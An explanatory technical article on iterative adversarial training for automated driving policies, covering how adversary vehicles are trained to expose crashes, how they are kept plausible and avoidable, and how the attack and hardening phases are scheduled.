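# Iterative adversarial training for driving policies: alternating attack and defence, and the choice of training opponents

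## The problem and the basic set-up

Iterative adversarial training is a method for making an automated driving system more robust. It involves two players in a simulated road scene. The ego is the vehicle under test, together with the driving policy that controls it. The adversary is a learned policy or search procedure designed to make the ego fail, usually by controlling another vehicle. Developers first freeze the ego and train the adversary to make it crash (the falsification phase), then freeze the adversary and train the ego to withstand it (the hardening phase). The two phases together make one cycle, and a training run goes through several cycles.

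The simplest useful scene has one ego car and one other car on a two-lane road. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) uses this scene, with eight possible starting positions for the other car around the ego.

### How a driving policy learns

A policy is a rule that turns the current situation into an action. On the two-lane road, the situation, or state, consists of the position, heading and speed of both cars, and an action might be to brake, speed up or change lane. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters. A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current state and the cars' actions. An episode is one run of the simulator, from a starting position to a crash or a time limit.

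At every step the simulator also computes a reward, a number that scores what just happened, such as a small positive value for forward progress or a large negative one for a collision. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^t as much. In reinforcement learning the policy drives many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Nobody shows the policy the right action, so it can learn only from situations that occur in its episodes.

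### Why ordinary traffic teaches little about rare danger

Background cars in a simulator mostly come from two sources. In log replay, they repeat trajectories that sensors recorded on real roads. In rule-based traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, and a rule called MOBIL controls lane changes. Neither kind of traffic challenges a driving policy much. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lamarck's Driving School* that recorded traffic is mostly common, low-risk driving, and *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes IDM and MOBIL as overly accommodating.

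Developers can script some hazards by hand. The simulator behind *DriveZero* (2026), a system that learns to drive partly from simulated experience, marks each car ahead of the ego as a braking candidate with probability 3%. Five times a second, each candidate has a 5% chance of starting an emergency stop. This gives the ego practice at responding to sudden braking, but not to hazards that nobody scripted.

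Dangerous situations are very rare in real driving. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a vehicle's reliability by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. A simulator covers miles faster and more cheaply than a road fleet, but the rarity of dangerous situations also makes it harder for a driving policy to learn.

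Suppose an episode without a crash returns 20 points, an episode with a crash returns −100, and one episode in 10,000 ends in a crash. The average return is then 19.988. A policy that avoided every crash would gain only 0.012 points, which is less than it might gain by driving slightly faster. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) describe the same effect in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, noting that the average can stay high even with a heavy penalty on failure. A batch of 1,000 episodes also has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, so most updates to the policy carry no direct information about crashing.

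Raising the penalty for accidents also raises the variance of the return. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows that if an accident has probability *p* and penalty *r*, then *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*, and the variance grows with *pr*². The accident penalty per episode has mean *pr* and, for small *p*, a standard deviation of about *r*√*p*. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is therefore about √*p*, whatever the penalty. A larger *r* gives accidents more weight against speed and comfort, but only a larger *p* makes their average penalty easier to estimate.

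Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, prove a related result about the gradient, the estimate of which way to move the policy's parameters. They divide training samples into rare critical ones and normal ones whose contributions average to zero. Leaving out the normal samples keeps the estimate correct on average. If the squared size of a sample's contribution does not depend on its group, leaving them out also reduces the variance to at most the critical share of its original value. With one critical sample in a million, the variance falls by at least a factor of a million. They also warn that crashes alone make a poor critical set, because the learner needs near misses too, in which it acted correctly and avoided a crash.

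An adversary is trained to produce critical episodes. An ordinary car on the two-lane road might keep its lane for hours, but an adversary can cut in or brake in front of the ego in most episodes, which raises *p* by orders of magnitude.

Leaving out uninformative samples, as Liu and Feng do, still gives an estimate for everyday traffic. An adversary, however, changes the traffic, so the ego maximises its return in a world more hostile than the one it will drive in. Ye and colleagues observe that replay, curriculum training (which orders scenarios by difficulty) and adversarial training all maximise the same expected return and differ mainly in the distribution of scenarios. They argue that a distribution can score high on danger and still train a worse driver. *RiskStage* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It fine-tuned three driving models on data with adversarial shares of 0, 25,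 50, 75 and 100%. On adversarial test scenes, all three had the fewest collisions at 100%. In closed-loop driving, where the model's own actions determine what it faces next, the best scores came at 25% or 50%, though the test had only ten scenarios, too few to establish the exact optimum.

### The game between ego and adversary

Reinforcement learning usually models its task as a Markov decision process, in which one learner acts in an environment whose rules stay fixed. That model no longer fits when a second car is also learning. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed using a broader model, the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions, a reward function for each player, and a discount factor.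 If the opponent has only one possible action, the game reduces to a Markov decision process.

Let θ stand for the parameters of the ego's policy and ψ for those of the adversary's. At step *t* the state is *s*, the ego's action is *a* and the adversary's action is *b*. The objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

In the formula, the sum is the ego's discounted return over one episode, and 𝔼 averages it over starting positions and any randomness in the policies and the simulator. The minimum selects, from the set Ψ of adversaries the designer allows, the one that makes this average lowest for a given ego. The maximum selects the ego with the highest average return against its own worst adversary.

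The idea comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to perform well despite bounded disturbances and errors in the model. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) were inspired by its H-infinity methods in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They treated the gap between simulator and reality as extra forces on a robot, and trained a second policy to choose those forces while the robot's own policy learned to cope with them. Ma and colleagues applied this to a car, with an adversary that disturbed the ego's own steering and acceleration. In *CRASH* and much other driving work, the adversary controls another vehicle instead.

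The limits on Ψ determine how difficult the adversary can make training. In the robot experiments, the limit was on the size of the adversary's force. With zero force the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the allowed force grows, training concentrates on an ever worse tail of outcomes, until the adversary can prevent the robot from ever succeeding. Driving has the same problem. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, note that an unconstrained adversary tends to create collisions that no driver could avoid. The ego then receives a large penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful or learns to drive far too timidly. The paper therefore requires that at least one policy could get through each scenario safely.

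Littman also shows why the minimum belongs in the formula. Policies learned to play a simple version of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid. Two of them used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action and does not account for a worst-case opponent. Both won more than 99% of their games against a random player. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither Q-learning policy won a single game against its challenger, so their results against the random player were a poor guide to how they would do against the worst opponent. Two policies that learned with a worst-case rule won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers, where perfect play would have won as often as it lost.

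Part of the trouble in that game was predictability, because every fixed attack has a perfect defence, just as any fixed choice in rock, paper, scissors loses to a player who knows it. The best policy may therefore have to choose at random. If policies can be random and there are finitely many states and actions, the two-player game with exactly opposed rewards has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still builds on this result. At the equilibrium, taking the maximum first gives the same value as taking the minimum first. The result guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that two neural networks trained in turns will reach it.

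### Falsification and verification

Falsification is the search for a sequence of events that breaks a requirement stated by the developer, for example that the ego vehicle never collides. Verification is a proof that no such sequence exists. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) also treats sampling-based falsification separately from formal methods.

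Suppose the other car on the two-lane road picks one of five manoeuvres every second for 20 seconds. With eight starting positions, there are about 760 trillion possible sequences. One sequence that ends in a collision is enough to falsify the requirement, and anyone can replay it, but verification has to account for all of them. Formal methods use a mathematical model of the system to prove that failures are absent, but they often cannot handle large systems. An adversary does not need such a model because it only has to act in the simulator and observe the result.

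A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that the driving policy is safe. As Corso and colleagues say, more sampling raises confidence, but complete coverage may take an impossibly large number of samples. The adversary may also have trained badly. Even a successful search doesn't estimate how likely failure is on a real road. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. An adversary that causes a crash in nine episodes out of ten may be exploiting the same weakness each time, and an ego that learns to survive it may have fixed only that weakness.

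### Opposed and partly opposed aims

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the negative of the ego's. In a general-sum game, the two rewards can be related in any way, so the players' aims may conflict only partly.

The objective above assumes a zero-sum game, but Ma and colleagues found three problems when they trained that way. Some egos became too cautious, some failed early in training and never recovered, and the adversary always settled on the maximum disturbance, so the ego overfitted to it. Their fix was to give the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum. While the ego is weak, a small disturbance does nearly as much damage as a large one and also earns the bonus. As the ego improves, stronger disturbances do enough extra damage to outweigh the lost bonus.

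*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a training method that addresses a different mismatch. Many driving adversaries earn reward only for collisions, while the ego's reward also covers progress and comfort. Such an adversary gets no reward for forcing the ego off the road without touching it, and the ego can overfit to avoiding collisions. ADV-0 therefore scores the adversary by the negative of the ego's full return.

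These two positions are more similar than they seem. Ma and colleagues were worried about how hard the adversary pushes, while the concern in ADV-0 is what it pushes towards. ADV-0 also penalises its adversary for straying too far from ordinary traffic, which is another term that the ego's reward does not contain. Similarly, *CRASH* states the two problems as opposites, with one player maximising collisions and the other minimising them, but the rewards it trains on are not exact negatives. With such rewards, training optimises something slightly different from the max–min formula, which describes what the designer wants. It is then safer to judge the ego by its crash rate, the share of test episodes that end in a collision, than by either player's reward.

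### Two decisions

A team that adopts this scheme still has to decide how to arrange the cycle, including how long each phase lasts, whether a player starts a new phase from its old parameters or from scratch, and when to stop.

Iterative adversarial training also requires a choice of which opponents the ego trains against. After three cycles on the two-lane road, three frozen versions of the other car form an opponent pool. The ego can train against the newest version alone (latest-only sampling), draw each episode's opponent from the pool with equal probability (uniform sampling), or meet some versions more often because they have higher ratings or beat it more often (prioritised sampling). Suppose the first version brakes hard in front of the ego and the third cuts in from the left. Under latest-only sampling, the ego gets no more practice at handling the braking and may forget how to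 respond to it.

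## Training an adversary that finds useful failures

Both decisions assume that the falsification phase produces an adversary worth training against. To build one, a team must choose what the adversary controls, what it is rewarded for, what it may not do and when to stop training it. A high crash rate alone doesn't show that these choices are good, because an adversary can achieve one by ramming the ego vehicle from behind.

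### What the adversary controls

In *CRASH*, the adversary drives the other car and knows the exact state of both cars. That car starts in one of eight equally likely positions, three behind the ego, three ahead and two alongside. The adversary in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) has less freedom. It sets the starting position and speed of a car ahead of the ego in a single lane, and then that car's acceleration for up to 20 seconds.

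The *CRASH* adversary is a policy, so it can respond when the ego brakes earlier than usual, whereas a fixed acceleration sequence continues as planned. A fixed sequence is easier to check for plausibility before the episode starts, but the ego may escape it by slightly changing its timing. Because a policy can adapt to such changes, it is a harder opponent and is also more likely to pursue the ego into a crash that no driver could avoid.

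In dense traffic, the designer must also decide which car attacks. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a method that scores the surrounding cars at every step and hands the attack to a different car once that car has ranked highest for five steps in a row. Between 12% and 16% of runs needed such a switch because the original attacker was no longer involved in the conflict.

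### A reward for causing collisions

The *CRASH* adversary learns with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The adversary usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by taking a random one. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Double DQN reduces this error by choosing the next action with one network and estimating its value with another that changes more slowly.

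Kulkarni and colleagues give the adversary this reward at each step:

$$r = 400\,r_c + 4\,r_x + 1\,r_y$$

The collision term r_c is 1 when the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The terms r_x and r_y reward the adversary for closing in on the ego along the road and across it. Both depend on a signed time to collision λ, the gap between the cars divided by their relative speed. Along the road,

$$\lambda_x=\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta v_x},\qquad r_x=\frac{-\operatorname{sign}(\lambda_x)}{1+e^{\,a-b\lambda_x}}$$

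where *a* and *b* are scaling constants. Suppose the adversary is 20 metres ahead of the ego and 5 m/s slower. Measuring both differences as adversary minus ego gives λ = −4, which means contact in four seconds, and the reward is positive. If the adversary is 5 m/s faster, λ is +4, the cars are drawing apart and the reward is negative.

The first version of the reward had only the collision term. When the adversary always started behind the ego, it learned quickly, because it only had to speed up and rear-end the ego. When it could start from any of the eight positions, learning slowed sharply. A collision ends the episode, so the adversary can earn the bonus at most once, and an untrained adversary that starts ahead of the ego seldom earns it. Every miss scores zero, whether by one metre or by fifty, so the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from wide ones. The time-to-collision terms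 supply that information at every step.

The relative weights of the reward terms also matter. Kulkarni and colleagues compared equal weights, weights of 100, 1 and 1, and weights of 400, 4 and 1, and the last set worked best. Each approach term lies between −1 and 1, so with these weights one step of approach earns less than 5 points, and a collision is worth more than 80 such steps. With equal weights, a collision is worth only about one or two steps of approach and also ends the episode, so the reward gives the adversary little incentive to complete the attack.

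With the tuned reward, the adversary reached a crash rate of 97% against a rule-based ego that used IDM and MOBIL, and 90% against an ego trained with DQN. Both figures are averages over ten trials of 10 million steps each.

These figures include all collisions, regardless of fault. The three starting positions behind the ego account for 37.5% of episodes, so a 90% crash rate must also include crashes from most of the other positions. But an adversary that starts ahead can slow down, let the ego pass and then ram it. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how many crashes were the ego's fault, and they leave a reward for such crashes to future work.

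### Searching for violations of a written requirement

Wang and colleagues avoid designing a reward for the adversary. They state the safety requirement in metric temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\,\text{collision}\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{reverse})$$

The operator **G** means "at all times", so the formula requires that the ego never collides and never drives backwards. Standard rules turn such a formula into a robustness value, a number that is positive when an episode satisfies the requirement and negative when the episode violates it. The size of the number measures how far the episode was from the boundary between satisfying and violating the requirement.

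The search uses the cross-entropy method. It samples many starting conditions and acceleration sequences, simulates each one against the frozen ego and ranks them by robustness. It then shifts its sampling distribution towards the few with the lowest robustness and repeats. Like the time-to-collision terms in *CRASH*, robustness gives a lower value to a near miss than to a wide one, but it follows directly from the requirement. It also extends to rules that are hard to express as a reward, such as a ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic.

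The ego first trained for 200,000 steps without an adversary, because it learned more slowly when attacks began too early. After that, the search ran every ten training iterations and supplied ten sequences that made the current ego fail. Wang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with the method of Pinto and colleagues, in which the adversary is a second learned policy. They trained ten egos per method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios based on recorded German motorway driving. For a braking assistant, the collision rate was 4.59% after ordinary training, 2.70% with the learned adversary and 0.015% with the search. For an adaptive cruise control system, the rates were 0.24%, 0.17% and zero.

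Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the learned adversary being trained to lower the ego's reward, not specifically to create danger. That may be true for the cruise control system, where the ego also lost reward for driving too slowly. It can't explain the gap for the braking assistant, whose reward was −1 for a collision or reversing and 0 otherwise, so the adversary gained only from those events. A more likely cause is the lack of any reward for near misses, which also slowed learning in *CRASH*. The learned adversary also received only one update for every ten of the ego's. And the braking assistant would have earned the maximum reward by standing still, because it earned nothing for progress.

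Search had a smaller advantage in a later comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) attacked cars that used adaptive cruise control and MOBIL lane changes. In 1,000 simulations of a single-lane platoon, the cross-entropy method found about 528 failures and a learned adversary about 104. On a multi-lane road, the learned adversary found 155 failures and the cross-entropy method 118, but the learned adversary's simulations took more than three times as long, so cross-entropy search still found more failures per hour. Search does well when a few numbers can describe the attack, but a learned policy becomes more useful when the attack has to combine steering and speed in response to other cars.

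### Resampling plausible traffic

An adversary with free control of a car may learn to drive in ways that nobody drives. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by limiting the adversary to possible paths predicted by a model of real traffic. It starts with a recorded scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, keeps the first second and replaces the next eight seconds of one car's path.

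A pretrained motion predictor proposes 32 candidate paths for that car, each with a probability. The method also stores the ego's five most recent runs through the same scene, as an estimate of where the ego will go. It then scores each candidate path *i*:

$$\text{score}_i = P_i\sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\,c_{ij}$$

Here P_i is the predictor's probability for the path and Q_j is the probability of the ego's stored run *j* under the policy that produced it. The factor c_ij is 0.99^k if the two cars first overlap at step *k*, and zero if they never overlap. This gives less weight to later collisions, where prediction is less certain. The path with the highest score becomes the attack. The adversary has no network of its own to train, and it adapts to the ego only through the stored runs.

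*CAT* made a pretrained ego crash in 69% of test scenes, compared with 66% for STRIVE, a method that optimises traffic inside a learned model. *CAT* took about 3 seconds per scene and STRIVE took 153, so generating a new attack for every training episode is practical with *CAT*.

The training results also show that implausible attacks can reduce how much of its route the ego completes. An ego that trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 19.9% of unmodified test scenes and 43.3% of scenes with *CAT* attacks. Training with *CAT* cut these rates to 13.4% and 28.2%, and the ego completed about 72% of its route in ordinary traffic. Attacks from hand-written rules cut the crash rates to 15.6% and 30.3%, but route completion fell to 62%, and that ego avoided some crashes by making less progress. When Zhang, Li and colleagues generated the *CAT* attacks once, before training, the crash rates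 were 17.2% and 37.0%, so part of the benefit came from updating the attacks as the ego changed. The same generator produced the attacks for training and testing, so the improvement in ordinary traffic is the more independent result.

### ADV-0: an adversary that follows the ego's weaknesses

*CAT* can only select from the paths its predictor proposes. As the ego improves, fewer of those paths make it fail. If one path in a thousand does, 32 independent draws include such a path only about 3% of the time. ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, therefore also trains the model that proposes the paths.

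The method begins by defining the ideal adversary, which balances harm to the ego's return against the penalty for straying from ordinary traffic. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. This problem has an exact solution. For a scene *X* and an adversary path *Y*,

$$P^{*}(Y\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z}\;P_{\text{prior}}(Y\mid X)\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(Y)}{\tau}\right)$$

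P_prior is the traffic prior, the probability that a car in ordinary traffic would take path *Y*. *J*(*Y*) is the current ego's return when the adversary takes that path, *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one, and τ is a temperature that sets how strongly the adversary favours damaging paths.

Suppose that, under the prior, a car keeps its lane with probability 0.9, which gives the ego a return of 50, and cuts in with probability 0.1, which gives it a return of 40. A temperature of 5 multiplies the odds of a cut-in by e², which raises its probability from 10% to about 45%. With a temperature of 1, the factor is e¹⁰ and the adversary cuts in more than 99.9% of the time. With a very high temperature, the adversary drives like ordinary traffic. A path with zero probability under the prior stays at zero, however much it would lower the ego's return.

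Nobody can compute *Z* over all possible paths, so ADV-0 approximates the ideal adversary. In each scene:

1. The current generator proposes a set of candidate paths.
2. A quick geometric calculation estimates the ego's return against each one. It compares the path with the ego's stored recent runs and checks for collisions and lost progress, without running the full simulator.
3. For the ego's own training, the method draws one candidate at random and favours those with low estimated returns.
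4. To train the generator, the method forms pairs of candidates and labels the one with the lower ego return as preferred. It discards pairs with similar returns or nearly identical paths.

The generator learns from these pairs through a technique that developers also use to train language models on human preferences. Rearranging the formula for the ideal adversary gives

$$-J(Y)=\tau\log\frac{P^{*}(Y\mid X)}{P_{\text{prior}}(Y\mid X)}+\tau\log Z$$

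When two paths belong to the same scene, subtracting one equation from the other removes *Z*. The generator can therefore learn from comparisons alone. For a preferred path Y_w and a rejected path Y_l, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)}-\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right]\right)$$

where G_ψ is the generator in training, G_ref is its frozen original version and σ is the logistic function. Minimising the loss makes the more damaging path more likely relative to the original traffic model. The labels always come from the ego's latest runs. Once the ego has learned to handle a cut-in, the cut-in no longer lowers its return much, and the generator stops learning to favour it.

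#### Results and ablations

Against trained egos, sampling paths from the traffic model by their ordinary probability caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes. Favouring paths that lower the ego's return raised this to 36.3%, and also training the generator raised it to 40.7%. Most of the increase therefore came from selecting paths, which needs no generator training. Training the generator had a larger effect on variety, as paths from rare clusters of behaviour rose from 14% to 25% of attacks.

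The egos that trained against these attacks also crashed less. The tests covered six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five random seeds for each, and five kinds of traffic. The average crash rate was 32.0% after training on recorded traffic, 27.9% with *CAT*, 25.8% with ADV-0's selection alone and 24.0% with the full method. The gap between the last two figures is smaller than the typical spread between seeds. It is probably real, because it is averaged over 30 runs per method, but a team training a single ego might not see it. On hazardous scenes from real driving logs, with traffic that reacted to the ego, the average minimum time to collision was 0.99 seconds with ADV-0, 0.83 with *CAT* and 0.59 with recorded traffic.

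One ablation tests whether the adversary should try to lower the ego's whole return rather than only cause collisions. When the return estimate counted only collisions, the trained ego crashed in 27.0% of tests. Adding progress to the estimate reduced this to 25.4%, and the full estimate reduced it to 24.0%. Running the complete simulator for every candidate path gave 23.7%, hardly better than the full estimate. The adversary has to rank paths by how bad they are for the ego, and a rough estimate usually ranks them correctly.

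Another ablation varied the temperature. The best value was 0.1, though this depends on the scale of the returns. At a temperature of 5, the attacks were too close to random traffic to expose weaknesses consistently. At a temperature near zero, the adversary always picked the worst path, and the ego again learned less. The paper's explanation is that such an adversary overwhelms the ego early in training. The full method took 5.9 hours for a million training steps on two graphics cards, compared with 4.0 hours for *CAT*.

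The theory behind ADV-0 supports less than the experiments do. A theorem states that the two players converge to a Nash equilibrium, but it assumes that each player solves its problem exactly and that the ego's objective includes the KL term. In the actual method the updates are approximate and the ego's reward has no such term. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the ego's return in real traffic:

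$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma\,V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\right]}$$

Here J_adv is the return against the adversary, V_max is the largest possible return and D_KL is the generator's divergence from the traffic prior. With a discount factor of 0.99, a divergence of only 0.01 makes the subtracted term 14 times V_max, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The bound also assumes that the prior closely matches real traffic.

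### Counting only avoidable crashes

An adversary that stays close to ordinary traffic takes plausible paths, but it can still cause crashes that the ego has no way to avoid. For example, a car can pull out two metres ahead of the ego at full speed, as people sometimes do. Mei and colleagues warned that such crashes spoil the ego's training. Developers also learn little about the driving policy from them, because a perfect driver would have crashed too.

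Counting only avoidable crashes requires a standard for which crashes a driver could have avoided. CARS takes its standard from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and refers to a "careful and competent" human driver. CARS replays each crash with the adversary on exactly the same path and a computer model of that driver in place of the ego. If the model avoids the collision, the crash counts as a failure of the ego.

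By this test, 88.7% of the collisions that CARS generated were avoidable, compared with 44.8% for SafeSim, another generator of dangerous traffic, and 7.3% for STRIVE. STRIVE's attacking cars also exceeded limits on acceleration, jerk or cornering force in 36% of time steps, while those in CARS did so in 0.04%. A team that ranked these generators by collisions alone could easily choose one whose collisions are mostly useless for finding faults in the ego.

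The result depends on the model driver. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with two others and found 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS collisions avoidable. Of these collisions, 73.8% were avoidable by all three models and 97.8% by at least one. All three models only brake, and the main one keeps to the ego's original path, so a crash that a driver could have escaped by steering may count as unavoidable. This probably contributes to the lower figure, 57.5%, at roundabouts. For training, it seems better to keep every crash that at least one model could avoid, because discarding any of them would lose a useful example.

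The replay is also limited when the adversary is a policy, because it shows only that a competent driver would have survived one recorded attack. A policy like the one in *CRASH* would have changed its actions once the driver braked. The test still handles ramming well. It doesn't count crashes in which another car hits the driver from behind, because braking doesn't help there.

Xiao and colleagues describe their adversary as optimised for avoidable collisions, but the reward they list contains no term for avoidability. The listed terms reward approaching the ego, staying close and colliding, and they use the model driver afterwards to assess whether the crashes were avoidable. Much of the high share of avoidable collisions seems to come from the path generator's design, which represents several possible manoeuvres at once. A version limited to one manoeuvre produced only 45.2% avoidable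 collisions. The study uses the adversary only for testing, so it doesn't show that an ego trains better on avoidable crashes.

### Making the adversary solve its own scenario

In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues train an adversary, the teacher, that must show each scenario has a solution. The teacher earns reward when cars driven by the ego, the student, collide, and loses reward if cars still collide when the teacher drives all of them. Both players are also rewarded for driving like the people in recorded data.

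Under this arrangement, when the teacher controls every car, it can drive the attacking cars gently and appear to solve a scenario that it made impossible for the student. The method prevents this by replaying the attacking cars' actions from one run in the other, so the teacher and the student face the same attack. It also splits the teacher into an attacker and a demonstrator, which stops the two from coordinating in ways the student couldn't learn.

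The student trained on motorway recordings and was then tested in more than 100 hand-designed dangerous scenarios. It collided in 8.2% of them, compared with 12.7% for an adversarial method called KING and 40.4% for plain imitation of human drivers. In ordinary motorway traffic it had no collisions, while KING's collision rate was 1.4%.

Removing the requirement that the teacher solve its own scenarios lowered the student's collision rate in the dangerous scenarios from 8.8% to 2.1%, but raised it in ordinary traffic from zero to 1.75%. The rate rose in ordinary traffic because the student had become overcautious and made extreme evasive manoeuvres when nothing was wrong. Tests against dangerous traffic alone would have missed this problem and favoured the worse driver.

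The requirement doesn't remove excessive caution in every case. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues also used the trained teacher to generate scenarios for two complete driving systems. Both then had no collisions in the dangerous scenarios, but one covered only 300 metres on average in ordinary motorway scenes, where an expert planner covered 483.

### When the adversary is good enough

A solvable scenario can still be too hard for the ego to learn from at its current stage. Wang and colleagues address this by training the ego alone first, and ADV-0 uses a moderate temperature. CARRL gives the adversary a limited budget of attacks, while Ma and colleagues give it a bonus for restraint. Other methods select scenarios that the ego sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

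The usual sign that an adversary has finished training is that its crash rate has stopped rising. *CRASH* measures this rate over the last 100 episodes. For a single adversary, a rate of 90% over 100 episodes has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small changes between checks mean little.

A steady crash rate can also hide a lack of variety. When Kulkarni and colleagues evaluate their adversary, it always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the ego and the simulator also contain no randomness, each starting position leads to the same episode every time, and 100 test episodes contain at most eight different ones. Before hardening begins, a team should therefore group the crashes by starting position and manoeuvre, and replay them with a competent driver in the ego's place. If most are the same rear-end collision, longer training with the same reward will probably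 produce more of them, and changing the reward or the starting positions is more likely to help.

Training the adversary for longer against a frozen ego also has diminishing benefits. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues found that their teacher's success kept rising against a frozen student because the teacher could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. When the student also learned, the teacher's success levelled off while the student continued to improve. The teacher also became a better driver, since it had to solve harder scenarios to keep beating the student.

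## Hardening the ego and arranging the cycle

Once a team can train an adversary that causes avoidable crashes, it can build the full cycle. The pseudocode below repeats the falsification and hardening phases K times and stores a copy of each player along the way.

```
ego       <- policy trained in ordinary traffic
adversary <- untrained policy
ego_pool  <- [copy of ego]
adv_pool  <- [ ]

for cycle = 1 to K:

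    # Falsification phase: freeze ego, train adversary
    repeat:
        run episodes of ego against adversary
        update adversary
    until the adversary meets its switching rule
    add a copy of adversary to adv_pool

    # Hardening phase: freeze adversary, train ego
    repeat:
        for each episode:
            with probability q, use ordinary traffic
            otherwise, choose an opponent from adv_pool
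        update ego
    until the ego meets its switching rule
    add a copy of ego to ego_pool
```

Freezing one player turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process for the other, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply. The stored adversaries form the opponent pool, and the stored egos let the team go back to an earlier version if a later one drives worse.

The pattern comes from Pinto and colleagues, whose algorithm starts both players with random parameters. The robot's policy, which has the ego's role, gets N₁ updates while the adversary stays fixed. The adversary then gets N₂ updates while the robot's policy stays fixed, and the two steps repeat. Before each update, the two current policies play a new batch of episodes. Each player continues from its latest parameters. The algorithm doesn't store older versions, so the robot trains only against the newest adversary.

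Driving researchers often change the start of the procedure by training the ego before introducing an adversary. An untrained ego crashes even when nothing attacks it, so an adversary would learn little from attacking it. In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) first train the ego on ordinary driving data until it has basic skills, then train an adversary against it.

### How long each phase lasts

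If N₁ and N₂ are small, the players improve in small steps and stay closely matched. If they are large, each phase trains the learner until it stops improving.

The main argument for short phases is that the ego can overfit to a frozen opponent. If the adversary on the two-lane road always cuts in from the left with a ten-metre gap, the ego can learn to brake whenever a car appears at that spot. It then learns nothing about a cut-in from the right or a sudden stop from more episodes against the same adversary. Pinto and colleagues give this risk as their reason for continuing to train the adversary. *CAT* takes the idea furthest by building each new attack from the ego's latest runs.

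Long phases make the results easier to interpret. An adversary that has trained to convergence is close to a best response, so its crash rate is a reasonable measure of how weak the ego is. After only a few updates, a low crash rate could mean that the ego is robust or that the adversary has hardly learned anything. Some attacks also take a long time to learn. Learning to brake, let the ego pass and then cut in may take millions of steps, and in short phases the ego keeps changing before the adversary has learned the manoeuvre.

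The drawback of long phases is that they take many training steps. The adversaries in *CRASH* trained for 10 million steps each, so ten falsification phases of that length would take 100 million steps, not counting the ego's own training.

### When to switch

The simplest rule is to switch after a fixed number of steps. Sharif and Marijan (2021) used this rule in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, where two egos and an adversary meet at a T-junction in the driving simulator CARLA. The egos trained for 300,672 steps without an adversary. The adversary then trained for 57,728 steps against one of the frozen egos, and both egos trained for another 133,888 steps with the frozen adversary present.

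Sharif and Marijan ran this schedule with two adversaries. One earned reward for collisions and for driving off the road, and the other only for driving off the road. Both trained for 101 episodes. The off-road adversary's reward levelled off about halfway through, but the collision-seeking adversary's reward was still fluctuating at the end. The schedule was therefore longer than the off-road adversary needed and probably too short for the other. However, a fixed schedule makes runs easier to compare, because each gets the same amount of training.

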